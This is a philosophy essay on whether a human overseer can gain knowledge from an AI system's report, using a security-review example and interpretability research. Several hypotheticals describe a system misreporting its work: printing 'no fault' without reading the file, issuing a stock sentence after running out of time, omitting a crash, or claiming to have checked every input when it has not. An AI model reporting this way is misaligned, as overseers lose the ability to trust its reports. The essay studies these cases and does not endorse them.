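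Kelly (2025) makes a similar point about ordinary evidentialism in *Varieties of Evidentialism*. He notes that someone could accept Feldman and Conee's principle about fitting the evidence without being an evidentialist. Timothy Williamson, for example, holds that people are justified in believing only what they know, and that everything they know is part of their evidence. On his view a justified belief always fits the evidence, but often the person has the evidence because she knows, rather than knowing because she has the evidence. Kelly therefore thinks evidentialists should say that a person's attitudes are justified *in virtue of* her evidence. An extended evidentialist has to make the same kind of claim about evidence that someone or something else has.

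### Which conditions the overseer can check

| Condition | In the example | What she can check |
|---|---|---|
| The source possesses *e* | The system has followed the data from all 340 places | Whether the system received the right file and read to the end |
| *e* supports *p* well enough | Following the data in this way would have revealed a fault | Very little, since she can't see *e* or judge it |
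| The source states *p* because of *e* | The report depends on the code and not on the release notes | Whether the report changes when someone edits the notes |
| The hearer believes *p* because the source stated it | She would not have believed it without the report | Her own reasons, as far as people can tell what moves them |
| The hearer has no undefeated defeater | She hasn't seen a log showing that the system stopped early | What she has seen and heard about the system and the update |

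She can check the conditions about herself much better than those about the system. A defender of the view can accept this, because a condition can hold without anyone knowing that it does. When she checks something about the system, such as whether it received the right file, she gains ordinary evidence of her own.

For *e* to support *p* "well enough for knowledge", it must be good enough that someone who possessed it, and believed *p* because of it, would know *p*. Making *p* very probable isn't enough. A system whose only evidence was that 98% of updates are clean would be in the position of the lottery ticket holder. And if Gettier's Smith had told his wife about the man with ten coins in his pocket, she would have had a true belief from a source with strong evidence, but no knowledge. This requirement already implies that *p* is true, though it does no harm to say so separately. Like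 Stella, the source itself might still not know *p*, because it might not believe *p*.

In the storage mix-up, the system possesses plenty of evidence and makes its statement because of it, but the evidence is about last month's code and doesn't adequately support a claim about this month's. The extended evidentialist can therefore say that the system gave the overseer no knowledge, without first deciding which description of the process is right.

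The case is harder when the source also has counterevidence. Suppose the system recorded a crash that suggested a fault, but its report depended only on the 340 inputs. It seems wrong to ignore the crash, so a defender might require that *e* still support *p* when combined with all the source's other evidence. But then Fred doesn't learn about the badger from Persia, because her doctor had warned her that her vision was unreliable. The defender can't distinguish the cases by saying that the warning was misleading, because if the update is clean, the crash was misleading too. Perhaps the difference is that the crash bears on the update itself, whereas the warning bore only on Persia's eyes, which were working normally. The defender would still have to explain why that matters.

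The condition that the hearer believes *p* because the source stated it is also ambiguous. Wright (2014), in *The Nature of Testimonial Justification*, imagines a con-man who says he is from London. His hearer might believe this because he recognises a London accent, in which case he uses the man's words as evidence and bases his belief on his own reasons. Or he might take the man's word for it, in which case he tries to base his belief on whatever justification the man has. Wright thinks a hearer can do either but never both, and that he acquires the speaker's justification only if he takes the speaker's word.

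If a careful overseer works out from the track record that the chance of a fault is 0.2%, and believes the update is clean for that reason, she is treating the report as evidence. On Wright's view, nothing the system found then supports her belief, so she seems to lose the benefit of the system's evidence by being careful.

An overseer might instead use the system's record to decide *whether* to take its word, and then take it. People often do this with doctors, as when a patient chooses a surgeon for her results and then believes what she tells him about his knee. Wright can allow for this, since he says a hearer may have reasons for thinking a statement true without basing his belief on them. But an overseer may find it hard to tell whether she is basing her belief on the record or on the system's word, and it would be strange if much depended on the difference.

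### A strong form and a weak form

None of the five conditions requires the hearer to have any evidence that the source is reliable. In the strong form of extended evidentialism, she doesn't need any, because the source's evidence justifies her belief. An overseer who installed the system this morning could therefore be justified in believing its first report. This contradicts ordinary evidentialism, under which only her own evidence can justify her belief.

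In the weak form, whether it is reasonable for her to believe *p* depends on her own evidence, and the source's evidence helps turn a reasonable true belief into knowledge. The weak form therefore also requires that her own evidence make it reasonable to believe *p*. It is compatible with ordinary evidentialism, because Feldman and Conee's principle is about justification and leaves open what else knowledge requires.

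The two forms give the following results for an update that is in fact clean. In each case the overseer has no defeater and believes the report because the system made it.

| | The system followed all 340 inputs | The system read last month's code |
|---|---|---|
| She knows that it has a good track record | She knows on both forms | Her belief is reasonable, but neither form gives her knowledge |
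| She installed it this morning | She knows on the strong form only | Neither form gives her knowledge |

So the two forms differ on only one of the four cases, the new system that happens to have excellent evidence. Reductionists and non-reductionists about testimony disagree about much the same case. BonJour's clairvoyant resembles the person who believes this system, except that he has a reliable power rather than a well-informed source. Anyone who thinks the clairvoyant is irrational will probably prefer the weak form.

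When the overseer knows the system's track record, the two forms agree that her belief is knowledge but explain why differently. On the strong form, the system's evidence justifies her belief, and the record may only remove her doubts. On the weak form, the record makes her belief reasonable, and the system's evidence ensures that she isn't merely lucky.

The strong form also needs an account of *how* justified the hearer is. In Peet and Pitcovski's example, a patient should still consult a second doctor, although the first has studied his case for a year. A defender could reply that a hearer gets support only from the evidence that led the speaker to make the statement, as the condition on the source's statement suggests. Peet and Pitcovski answer a reply of this kind by saying that the doctor's statement may depend on everything she has learnt in the year. The patient would then get the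 support of all her evidence, and it would still be unclear why he should consult a second doctor. The weak form avoids this difficulty because the patient's own evidence is thin, so it is reasonable for him to ask again even if the first doctor's evidence is good enough to give him knowledge.

Some views fall between the two forms. Wright describes Paul Faulkner's view, on which it is irrational to believe a speaker without any reason to think her statement is true. But the hearer's reasons only connect him to the speaker's justification, which is what supports his belief. For the overseer, this view gives the same results as the weak form. She needs a track record, or something like one, before the system's evidence can support her belief.

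### Earlier versions of the idea

The application of extended evidentialism to AI is reconstructed from work about human speakers. The name isn't established and could mislead. Kelly notes that philosophers use "evidentialism" for several views, including the view that there are no practical reasons for belief. "Extended" might also wrongly suggest that the system becomes part of the overseer's mind, like Otto's notebook. On this view, the evidence stays with the system and the overseer never possesses it.

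The basic idea goes back at least to Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). Hardwig lists things he believes without having evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. His central example is a physics experiment whose paper had 99 authors. No member of the team could have done all the work, and many couldn't have said how the team arrived at a particular number. If knowing the result required having all the evidence for it, no member would know it. Hardwig concludes that either the team knows it as a group or a person can know something through evidence that only other people have.

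Hardwig's view is closer to the weak form than to the strong one. His layman has good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons, and those reasons are the layman's own evidence. The experiment also differs from the overseer's case, because presumably somebody on the team could explain each number. When a system is opaque to everyone, the evidence may exist even though no one could explain it.

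Tyler Burge's *Content Preservation* (1993) goes further towards the strong form. Burge, a non-reductionist, calls the hearer's default right to believe what she is told an "entitlement". This entitlement isn't enough for knowledge. What she knows also depends on the speaker's justification, so the justification behind it extends beyond her own. Burge compares testimony with memory. A mathematician may remember a theorem she proved last year but forget the proof, and her belief can still have the support that the proof gave it. Memory adds nothing to that support, and on Burge's view testimony needn't add anything either.

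Burge's entitlement is more limited in practice than it sounds. Wright quotes Burge's later remark that adults commonly also need some empirical evidence to outweigh reasons for doubt. More importantly for AI, Burge (1997), in *Interlocution, Perception, and Memory*, denies that the entitlement covers clocks, because it depends on a connection between assertion, reason and truth, and a clock's output is neither an assertion nor any other expression of reason. Applying Burge's view to the overseer would therefore require showing that her system's report expresses reason, which an extended evidentialist wouldn't have to show.

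Frederick Schmitt holds the version closest to the strong form. His *Justification, sociality, and autonomy* (1987) discusses two kinds of individualism about justified belief. On the extreme kind, which he associates with Locke, a person is justified only if she has first-hand justification, so an overseer who can't read the code could never be justified in believing that it is clean. The milder kind, which he traces to Hume, resembles reductionism and would let her rely on a good track record. In 2006 he held that hearers can be justified by "transindividual" reasons, meaning reasons the speaker has. As Peet and Pitcovski report this later view, the hearer's belief rests on "the very grounds" of the speaker's belief.

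An extended evidentialist looks at the evidence that led to the speaker's statement, rather than the grounds of her belief. If a hearer could share only the grounds of a speaker's belief, Stella would have nothing to give her pupils, because she doesn't believe what she teaches. Schmitt himself seems to have moved in this direction. In a later chapter, *The Assurance View of Testimony*, he accepts that a speaker can give knowledge by asserting what she doesn't believe, and observes that such speakers often have good reasons for believing it.

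The same chapter raises a difficulty for the strong form. Plausibly, a reason must have some content that the person whose reason it is can recognise. The overseer has no idea what the system found at the 340 inputs, so under this requirement its findings can't be among her reasons. Schmitt thinks his own view of testimony may have to reject the requirement, since small children learn from testimony before they can recognise much about it, but he counts having to reject it as a disadvantage. He also finds it more plausible that the content of a hearer's reason is simply that the speaker asserted *p* than that it comes from the speaker's reasons. He classes the transindividual view as non-evidentialist, because he uses "evidentialism" for the view that testimony supports belief by giving the hearer evidence.

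Wright's transmission view is the most general of these. On this view, if the hearer takes the speaker's word for *p*, whatever gives the speaker justification for *p* also gives it to the hearer. The hearer needn't be aware of what that justification is. Wright compares this to acquiring ancient Roman coins. A buyer can't get more than 68 coins from a collector who has 68, though he may end up with more if he already had some. Unlike a collector who sells her coins, a speaker keeps her justification when she passes it on.

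The example of the buyer's extra coins points to a gap in the five conditions. Suppose the system has excellent evidence about the code the company wrote itself, but is only guessing about the code from an outside supplier. It states that the whole update is clean. The overseer has already paid a team to review the supplier's code, and they found nothing wrong. Together, she and the system have good evidence about the whole update, and Wright would say that she, unlike the system, can be justified in believing that all of it is clean. But one of the five conditions fails, because the system's evidence doesn't support *p* well enough by itself. A defender should probably revise the list so that the source's evidence and the hearer's can support *p* together.

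Wright also discusses what a hearer may say when someone challenges her belief. He quotes Benjamin McMyler, who holds that a person who believes something on a speaker's authority is entitled to refer challenges back to the speaker. Suppose the overseer's manager asked how she knew that the update was clean. If a colleague had told her, she could send the manager to the colleague, who could show him the evidence. If an opaque system had told her, the manager could question the system, but he would only get more of its output.

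Wright's view differs from extended evidentialism in two ways. He takes no position on what the speaker's justification consists of, so a reliabilist could accept the transmission view and say that the speaker's reliability passes to the hearer. He also requires the source to have justification, which he thinks instruments lack in any meaningful sense. On his view, it therefore makes no sense to take an instrument's word for something, although people can rely on instruments by assuming that they are accurate. If the overseer's system is an instrument, she can't acquire justification from it in the way Wright describes. Extended evidentialism requires only that the system possess evidence and make its statement because of that evidence.

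## Arguments for and against counting evidence the believer cannot access

The five conditions define extended evidentialism but don't give a reason to accept it. Ordinary evidentialism is simpler because it counts only the evidence that the hearer possesses. Anyone who also counts the source's evidence should be able to point to something that the simpler theory can't explain. Defenders have some candidates, adapted from work on human testimony.

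### What people know on thin evidence

Most people who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia can't say who told them. As Schmitt remarks, people absorb much of what they believe "from the air", without noticing that anyone has asserted it. They can hardly have good evidence about a source they never noticed. This suggests what we can call the gap argument:

1. People know a great many things only because others have told them.
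2. The evidence they possess for these things is often too weak to give knowledge.
3. So something besides their own evidence helps to make these beliefs knowledge.
4. The best candidate is the evidence of the people who told them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports the second premise when it calls a speaker's bare word "a very weak basis" for belief, since speakers can lie, make mistakes or express themselves badly. The worry also applies to all that a person has learnt from others, because nobody has checked enough testimony for herself to support all of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* lists this problem as the "insufficient inductive base".

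Reductionists can answer that the hearer's evidence is better than it looks. An adult has spent decades seeing maps, watching quiz shows and hearing people correct each other, so she would probably have found out by now if Canberra weren't the capital of Australia. When a hearer has no such evidence, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia's example of someone who believes a random blogger, reductionists can say that her belief isn't knowledge.

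Small children again pose a difficulty. A three-year-old can surely learn from her parents that her grandmother lives in Leeds. If her scant evidence about her parents is enough, it's hard to see why the blogger's reader doesn't also gain knowledge. The obvious difference is between the sources rather than the hearers, since the parents know where the grandmother lives, whereas the blogger may be guessing.

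So the argument supports its third step well. It supports the fourth less well, because a reliabilist can say that the parents' reliability fills the gap, whatever evidence they have. The argument is also weaker for AI systems than for parents. Whether an overseer who installed her system this morning knows what it tells her is the question at issue, so nobody has to grant that she does. An overseer who has a good track record to go on has much better evidence than the three-year-old, but it is mostly evidence that the system is probably right, and the lottery case suggests that a high probability may not be enough for knowledge. Her gap would then lie between reasonable belief and knowledge, which is where the weak form of extended evidentialism requires it to be.

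### What people have forgotten

Beddor, in *Prospects for Evidentialism*, recounts Alvin Goldman's case of Ichabod, who forms a belief on excellent evidence and then gradually forgets the evidence but keeps the belief. Suppose that he spent a week in a naval archive twenty years ago and established that his great-grandfather's ship sank in 1916. Today he remembers only that it sank in 1916. Goldman thinks that someone like this could still be justified. The case is the basis for a memory argument:

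1. People can still know something after they have forgotten all their evidence for it.
2. The forgotten evidence still supports their belief.
3. So evidence can support a belief even if the believer can't access it.
4. Evidence that only a source has doesn't differ from forgotten evidence in any way that matters.
5. So a source's evidence can support a hearer's belief.

Philosophers often compare testimony with memory. Burge does, and so does Faulkner's *Conspiracies and Lyes* (1998), which also compares testimony with perception. Schmitt's comparison fits this argument well. He says that to remember something, a person need only believe it because she believed it before, and needn't recognise that she did. Similarly, a hearer can believe something because somebody asserted it, without recognising that anybody did.

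Objectors will reject the fourth premise because Ichabod once had the evidence he has forgotten. He read the ship's papers, judged what they showed and formed his belief in response. The overseer has never judged what her system found in the code, so she has no earlier judgment to retain.

It isn't obvious why it should matter so much whether the believer once had the evidence. *The Nature of Testimonial Justification* describes an astronomer who writes in her diary that the sky was too cloudy to observe on 25 January. Months later, another astronomer reads the entry and believes it. Suppose the first astronomer has completely forgotten that night and reads the entry too, so that both learn the same thing from it. If what she saw that night supports her belief even though she can't recall it, it seems arbitrary to say that it doesn't support her colleague's. An objector can reply that the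 diary entry is itself new evidence for both of them, and that neither gets anything more. But she then has to explain why Ichabod's week in the archive still counts for him when the first astronomer's night at the telescope doesn't count for her.

Objectors have a better point about trust. Unlike Ichabod's memory, speakers sometimes want to deceive their hearers. Ichabod can also hardly avoid relying on his memory, whereas the overseer can decline to rely on a system she knows nothing about. So she may need a reason to trust the system, even though he needs none to trust his memory. That counts against the strong form but not the weak form, which already requires such a reason.

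A reliabilist can also offer an alternative to the second premise, that Ichabod knows because his memory is good. But anyone who accepts that the lost papers support his belief must also accept that inaccessible evidence can support a belief.

### When a good source has bad grounds

Beddor also imagines Sherlock Holmes with strong evidence that the butler did it. In an uncharacteristic lapse, Holmes ignores the evidence and reaches the same conclusion by reading tea leaves. Suppose he then tells Watson, who knows Holmes's splendid record and nothing about the tea leaves. The butler did do it, so Watson's belief is true, but he doesn't seem to know it. The bad-grounds argument starts from there:

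1. When Holmes follows the clues and tells Watson who did it, Watson knows.
2. When Holmes reads the tea leaves instead, Watson doesn't know, even if Holmes is right.
3. Watson's own evidence is equally good in both cases.
4. So something besides Watson's own evidence affects whether he knows.
5. The best explanation is that his knowledge depends on the evidence because of which Holmes spoke.

Holmes has the same evidence in both cases. If the argument works, a source that has good evidence but speaks for some other reason gives its hearers no support for believing what it says.

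Many philosophers would instead explain the case through safety, without appealing to anyone's evidence. On this view, Watson doesn't know who did it because he could easily have been wrong. The tea leaves might easily have pointed to the cook, and then he would have believed that the cook did it.

An example that Wright takes from Goldman seems to favour safety. Henry is driving through the countryside with his son and points out a cow and a barn. The barn is real, but Henry doesn't know that the district is full of papier-mâché barn fronts that look real from the road. Wright thinks the son's belief about the barn is worse than his belief about the cow, because Henry could easily have been looking at a fake. But Henry sees the barn as clearly as the cow. A defender could say that the same clear view is weaker evidence in a district full of fakes, but she would then be using luck to explain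 the quality of the evidence.

To show that safety isn't the whole explanation, she needs a source that has bad grounds but could not easily have been wrong. Suppose a company's programmers are so careful that this update could not easily have contained a fault. The system prints "no fault" without opening the file, and an overseer who knows nothing about the programmers believes the report. The overseer's belief could not easily have been false, so it meets the simplest version of the safety requirement, but she has learned nothing about the code from the system.

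Safety theorists can reply that her way of forming beliefs is unsafe, because she would have believed the same report about a faulty update from a careless company. With this reply, they too have to consider how the source produces its reports. The two sides still disagree about whether what they find there is evidence for the hearer's belief or only protection against luck. That disagreement may not matter much to an overseer who wants to know whether the report is reliable.

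Even if the argument succeeds, it supports only the weak form. The tea leaves keep Watson from having knowledge, but he has done nothing unreasonable, and nobody would say he ought to have doubted Holmes.

### Two overseers with the same evidence

Nadia and Ruth oversee AI systems at different companies. Each reads her system's report, "this update contains no security fault", and knows that independent teams have confirmed the system's last 300 reports. Both new reports are true. Nadia's system traced the data from every input. Ruth's ran out of time and printed a stock sentence its developers had written for such cases.

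On the strong form, the findings of Nadia's system help to justify her belief, and nothing similar helps to justify Ruth's. Critics who raise the access objection find this hard to accept, because Ruth has done everything that Nadia has done and neither could discover the difference by thinking harder. They argue that if justification is supposed to guide people in deciding what to believe, it has to depend on something they can consult.

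Wright defends the opposite verdict with a similar pair of cases. Eric asks his doctor about a rash. The doctor identifies the condition correctly and can distinguish it from another that causes a similar rash. Eric's double has equally good reasons to trust his own doctor, who gives the same correct diagnosis but has never heard of the other condition. Wright thinks that Eric's belief is better justified because his doctor is more competent.

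Critics can appeal to a thought experiment from Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen, in which a demon secretly makes a person's perception and reasoning unreliable, while everything seems the same to the person. Lehrer and Cohen hold that the person's beliefs are as justified as before. If they are right, it's hard to see why Ruth or Eric's double should be less justified because their source was unlucky.

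Wright replies that Eric's double seems equally justified only because he is unaware of his doctor's limits. Ignorance doesn't improve anyone's position, he argues, unless the unknown fact is misleading. In one of his examples, a woman reads the correct time, 17:35, from a clock that stopped exactly 24 hours earlier. She would be better off if she knew it had stopped. In another, a man reads the correct time from a working clock and is better off for missing a sign that falsely labels the clock as broken.

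The stopped clock doesn't really help Wright, though. He introduces the woman as someone whose belief we can suppose to be justified, but whose ignorance keeps her from *knowing* the time. If Ruth is like her, Ruth and Nadia are equally justified but only Nadia knows that her update is clean, as the weak form implies. In any case, Wright hopes to persuade people who haven't yet sided with his opponents, and doesn't expect to convert the committed ones.

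The strong form looks worse when we ask what the two women should do. If a second check is easy, both should run it, for the same reasons that the patient should ask the second doctor. If Nadia's belief were much better justified than Ruth's, we would expect her to need the check less. Peet and Pitcovski conclude from cases like this that anyone who believes in transmitted justification must separate it from what people can reasonably do. It is then unclear what this justification is for. A defender of the strong form could still use "justified" for a kind of support that gives Nadia no guidance, but ordinary evidentialists were never arguing about that. The strong form fails as a theory of what it is reasonable for her to believe.

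Peet and Pitcovski think that their argument also counts against the idea that testimony transmits knowledge. If Nadia knows that the update is clean, and people may always act on what they know, then she can skip the check. A defender of the weak form must therefore deny that knowing something is always enough for acting on it. This concession seems reasonable, since a pilot who knows that she has lowered the wheels still goes through the checklist before landing.

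### What it takes to possess evidence

Defenders of the strong form might ask what kind of access their critics have in mind, since evidentialists disagree about what it takes to possess evidence, and each of the main proposals has a case it handles awkwardly. Perrine's *Evidentialism, Knowledge, and Evidence Possession* (2018) argues that the available accounts fail and that a better one is unlikely. Beddor considers the problem of explaining possession a more fundamental challenge to evidentialism than the usual counterexamples. Fratantonio's chapter *Evidentialism* (distinct from Feldman and Conee's paper of the same title) covers much of the same ground and is more sympathetic.

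| What a person's evidence includes | The difficulty | Discussed by |
|---|---|---|
| Only what she is thinking about now (Feldman) | She would lose most of her knowledge whenever she fell asleep | Perrine |
| Everything stored in her mind | Sara's mind contains a memory of rain on a day when she was three, but she could recover it only through years of therapy | Perrine |
| What she is aware of, or would tend to bring to mind if she considered the question (Kevin McCain) | A prejudiced psychologist has done sound studies, but when he considers their conclusion he thinks of his prejudices instead | Perrine |
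| What she is aware of, or could bring to mind by reflecting | Hal can't reflect at will, but he knows which city his sister lives in | Perrine |
| Whatever she believes | Clarence believes, for no good reason, that he will be president, and his belief would then be evidence for itself | Beddor |
| Whatever she knows | A man reasonably concludes that nobody can enter his office because he has locked the door, but the lock is broken | Fratantonio |

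Another proposal is that a person's evidence consists of what she is justified in believing. This handles the case of Clarence, but evidentialists can't easily accept it. They want to explain justification in terms of evidence, so, as Beddor points out, it would be circular for them to explain the possession of evidence in terms of justification. Equating evidence with knowledge may raise the same problem, if justification is part of knowledge.

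All of these proposals place a person's evidence within her own mind, so the strong form gains little from its critics' failure to agree on an account of possession. Beddor shows the appeal of placing evidence there with a simple case. A tree has 52 rings, which is excellent evidence that it is 52 years old. Clara has never examined the tree or heard anything about it. If she happened to believe that it was 52 years old, the rings would not justify her belief.

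An extended evidentialist can agree about Clara, because nobody has told her anything. Suppose instead that a forester counts the rings and tells her that the tree is 52 years old. The rings are now part of why she believes it, though she still doesn't possess them as evidence. The extended evidentialist therefore needs the claim that evidence can support a belief when only the source possesses it, but doesn't need a new account of possession. The strong form of the view makes this claim about justification and so conflicts with every proposal in the table, but none of the proposals rules out the weak form, which makes the claim only about knowledge.

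Sara's memory of the rain is still somewhere in her mind, whereas Ichabod's evidence about the ship is gone. Yet it is more tempting to say that his evidence supports his belief than that her memory would support a belief about the weather that day. He formed his belief *because of* his evidence, but if Sara now believed that it had rained, the buried memory would play no part in her belief. So perhaps a belief's history matters more than what evidence the believer can now access. But the overseer's belief would then need the right kind of history too.

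### Resting a belief on evidence one has never met

Evidentialists hold that a well-founded belief must be based on the evidence that supports it. Critics who raise the basing objection can fairly ask how Nadia could base a belief on evidence that her system found but she has never seen.

Fratantonio divides theories of basing into two main kinds. On causal theories, a belief rests on a piece of evidence only if the evidence causes it. Nadia seems to meet that requirement, since the findings caused the report and the report caused her belief. But causing a belief isn't enough to be its basis, as an example from Alvin Plantinga shows. A man suddenly sees Silvia, gets flustered and drops his tea, which scalds his leg. He believes that his leg hurts. Seeing Silvia helped cause that belief, but it isn't his evidence that his leg hurts.

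A defender can say that Nadia's case is different because the findings bear on what she believes, and the report preserves that connection. If the system had found a harmful input, it would have reported a fault and she would have believed there was one. Nothing about Silvia bears on whether the man's leg hurts. This answer is promising, but it also applies to a thermometer, whose user would have formed a different belief if the room had been colder. The defender must add that the findings are evidence, and not just a cause of her belief that varies with the facts.

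On doxastic theories, the believer must think that her evidence supports what she believes. The usual example is a superstitious lawyer whose tarot cards indicate that his client is innocent. He goes back to the evidence, sees that it does show her innocence and believes she is innocent on that basis, although the cards convinced him. Nadia has no such thoughts about the findings, because she doesn't know what they are. At most she thinks that *whatever* the system found supports its report. But Ruth thinks the same about her system, which found nothing. Fratantonio notes that doxastic theories may demand too much reflection from ordinary believers, so a defender could reject them but can't use them.

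Wright suggests that a hearer who takes a speaker's word tries to base her belief on the speaker's justification. This doesn't settle the matter either, because a hearer can try and fail, and Ruth tries as hard as Nadia does.

It would be simpler to say that the system's report rests on its findings and Nadia's belief rests on the report, which is all the weak form needs. On that view, whether she *knows* depends on what the report rests on, but she needn't believe anything directly because of the findings. Watson's case has the same structure, since what he knows depends on whether Holmes used the clues, which Watson never sees.

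On the strong form, however, the findings must justify Nadia's belief as evidence, so her belief must be based on the findings themselves. Some causal theorists might accept such a basing relation. It will not satisfy anyone who thinks that a well-founded belief reflects how well the believer has handled her evidence, because Nadia hasn't handled the findings at all. The basing objection therefore leaves the strong form with a serious unsolved problem, though it doesn't refute the strong form by itself.

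### Contrary evidence and other people's evidence

Suppose Nadia's system, like the one described earlier, ignored a crash and left it out of its report. The findings about the inputs alone leave a 0.1% chance that the update is faulty. But such a crash is 50 times as likely with a faulty update as with a sound one, so including it raises the chance to about 5%. If the system's evidence counts towards Nadia's justification, which figure should we use?

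Both options are a problem for the strong form. If only the favourable findings count, a source could make its hearers more justified by ignoring awkward evidence. If the crash counts too, an event Nadia has never heard of lowers her justification, and we would have to call her less reasonable than she was a minute earlier, though nothing has changed for her. Defenders of the weak form can answer this scope objection more easily, by saying that Nadia is as reasonable as before but doesn't know that the update is clean. We already accept that facts people are unaware of can keep them from knowing something, as when someone reads the right time from a stopped clock.

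Even so, the crash is as misleading as the sign by the clock, and the man who missed the sign still knows what time it is. Perhaps the crash matters when the sign doesn't because the system had evidence of a fault and did nothing with it, whereas nobody involved in telling the time ignored the sign. A system that ignores crashes might well have made the same report if the update had been faulty. If it had investigated and found that a failing disk caused the crash, it could have left the crash out of its report without harm. But Persia ignored a warning too, so a defender who accepts this reasoning may have to deny that Fred learns about the badger from her.

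Anyone who counts other people's evidence must also specify whose counts. If one of Nadia's colleagues has privately read the code and found it clean but has told no one, his evidence surely doesn't support Nadia's belief. But the immediate source can't be the only one whose evidence counts. If a messaging program forwards the system's report to Nadia's phone, the program has no evidence about the code, yet her belief is no less supported than if she had read the report on the original screen.

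A reasonable rule is that favourable evidence counts if it helps explain why the statement was made and why it was accurate, however many steps back the evidence lies. This excludes the silent colleague and includes the system behind the messaging program. It also fits a case of Lackey's that Schmitt discusses. Ben tells Kate that their boss is having an affair, and Earl overhears. Schmitt holds that Earl gets the same reason to believe it as Kate does, although Ben wasn't speaking to him. The rule agrees, because Ben's evidence helps explain his statement whoever hears it. Similarly, an engineer who read the report over Nadia's shoulder, and had reasons as good as hers to trust the system, would learn from it too.

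That rule doesn't apply to unfavourable evidence. The crash did nothing to explain the report, but it still seems to matter. Evidence may even count against Nadia's belief when her source has never had it. Fratantonio describes Goldberg's view that evidence a person *should have known* can defeat her belief. Suppose a supplier has published a warning about some code in the update, and Nadia's job includes reading such warnings. On Goldberg's view, the warning could undermine her belief even though neither she nor the system has seen it, but it might not if reading warnings were somebody else's job.

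A defender therefore needs one rule for evidence supporting a belief and another for evidence against it. This is untidy, but the problem isn't unique to the weak form. Anyone who thinks unseen evidence can sometimes destroy knowledge has to say when it does, even if they have no interest in extending evidence to sources.

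## Whether an AI system holds evidence and speaks from it

Nadia's system meets the conditions of extended evidentialism by stipulation. The view is useful to a real overseer only if real systems sometimes have evidence and make their statements because of it.

Since a system may know nothing, extended evidentialism needs a standard of possession that doesn't require knowledge. By one suitable standard, a system possesses information if it represents the information internally and can use it to reach conclusions that the information bears on. A disk that stores the update fails this standard because it can't use the code to answer a question.

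### Where a system's evidence could come from

The input is the obvious candidate for the system's evidence. The 500,000 lines are evidence about the update, but the system possesses only what it has taken in. A language model may be unable to process that many lines at once, so the system might work through them in pieces and keep notes. By the time it writes its report, it may have only the notes, much as Ichabod remembers when the ship sank but not the papers that showed it. The notes support "no security fault" only if they cover every piece and the connections between pieces, since a value that isn't checked in one file may cause a fault in another. If the system also runs the program and feeds it malformed data, the results are further evidence about this update.

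A system can look things up too. If it checks a public list of known faults and finds none for the update's outside components, that is weak evidence, because the list can't include faults that nobody has found. Most of what a system retrieves is other people's testimony, so it needs some way to tell good documents from bad ones. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) gives grounds to doubt that it has one. Its experiments varied how rigorous a source's methods sounded and whether its statistics were possible. The four language models tested responded to how rigorous the methods sounded, but replacing valid statistics with impossible ones changed the study's index of their response by no more than 0.03. Letting the models reason in writing first didn't help. A system like that may have a careful security audit, but it might give as much weight to a fake one with the right vocabulary.

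Many systems also write a "chain of thought", text in which the model works on a problem before answering. This text can count as evidence even though the system produced it, just as a person's long division supports her answer even though she wrote it herself. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that imitating the steps of human reasoning is a kind of reasoning and can produce new information. If the system works out that input 212 passes a length check and therefore can't overflow the memory set aside for it, the system has a result it didn't have before. The sentence "I have now checked every input" is less useful, because a model can write it whether or not it has checked them.

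The system's evidence might also include its training data, the enormous body of text from which a language model learns. Krzanowski and Lipińska hold that the only genuine sources of a model's content are this data and the people who produce and interpret it. The training data would be enough for some statements, as when a chatbot repeats what pharmacologists have found about aspirin. But people wrote the training text before this update existed, so the text can't show that the update is clean. It can support general claims that the system needs to make sense of the code, such as that a certain way of copying text into memory is dangerous.

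After training, the system keeps mostly patterns in its weights, the parameters that training sets. Some work like remembered facts, and others are more like a skill. A radiologist has learnt from thousands of scans to tell a tumour from a shadow, but when asked for evidence that this patient has a tumour, she points to this patient's scan. Likewise, a pattern that helps the system recognise unchecked inputs is part of its ability to read code, and the code is still the evidence. A pattern that associates the words "minor fixes only" with clean updates may be accurate on average, but it supports only the claim that the update is *probably* clean, and the lottery case suggests that this isn't enough for knowledge.

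So if the system has evidence good enough for knowledge, that evidence is almost certainly the code itself, which the system interprets using what it learned in training.

### Plausible text or weighed evidence?

Sceptics would deny that the system possesses any of this as evidence. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describe a language model's output as a random walk on a graph whose points are words or parts of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, given the text so far, and one is drawn. They argue that nothing in this procedure refers to truth, so true and false continuations come about in the same way. An answer matches the facts only when the probabilities happen to match them or when something outside the model constrains the probabilities. They think that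 giving the model documents to consult makes it more convincing but doesn't add to its knowledge.

Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, reach a similar conclusion from the definition of knowledge. They argue that belief is a mental state and machines have no mental states, so crediting a model with knowledge is a category mistake. This is not a problem for an extended evidentialist, who doesn't require the source to know anything. The random-walk argument is a more serious threat because it leaves no role for evidence.

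But we can't tell from the description of the walk how the model arrives at its probabilities. Suppose it has to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". It might give "8" a high probability because "8", "legs" and "webs" often occur together, or it might first work out that the animal is a spider. Either way, the output is a walk on the graph. Researchers have to look inside the model to find out which happens.

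Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this with several of Anthropic's Claude models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every position in the text as a long list of numbers, *h*. The researchers measured how a small change to this list at layer ℓ alters the final list, from which the model's next word is read off, and averaged the effect over a thousand prompts:

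J<sub>ℓ</sub> = E[∂h<sub>final</sub> / ∂h<sub>ℓ</sub>]

The average covers effects on later positions as well as the current one. The "Jacobian lens", as the researchers call it, applies J<sub>ℓ</sub> to the model's state at some moment, then applies the model's own procedure for turning states into words. The result is a ranking of the words that the state tends to make the model say, now or later. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that the lens shows the word "ERROR" when a Claude model reads code containing a bug that nobody has pointed out.

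A word in the readout might still be a by-product that has no effect on the model's output. To check, Gurnee and colleagues altered the model's state and looked at how its output changed. In the example about webs, the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. When they swapped the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step. The swap produced the answer that matched the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

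In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its internal state. Some of its answers changed accordingly, but others didn't.

| Task | Normal result | Result after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
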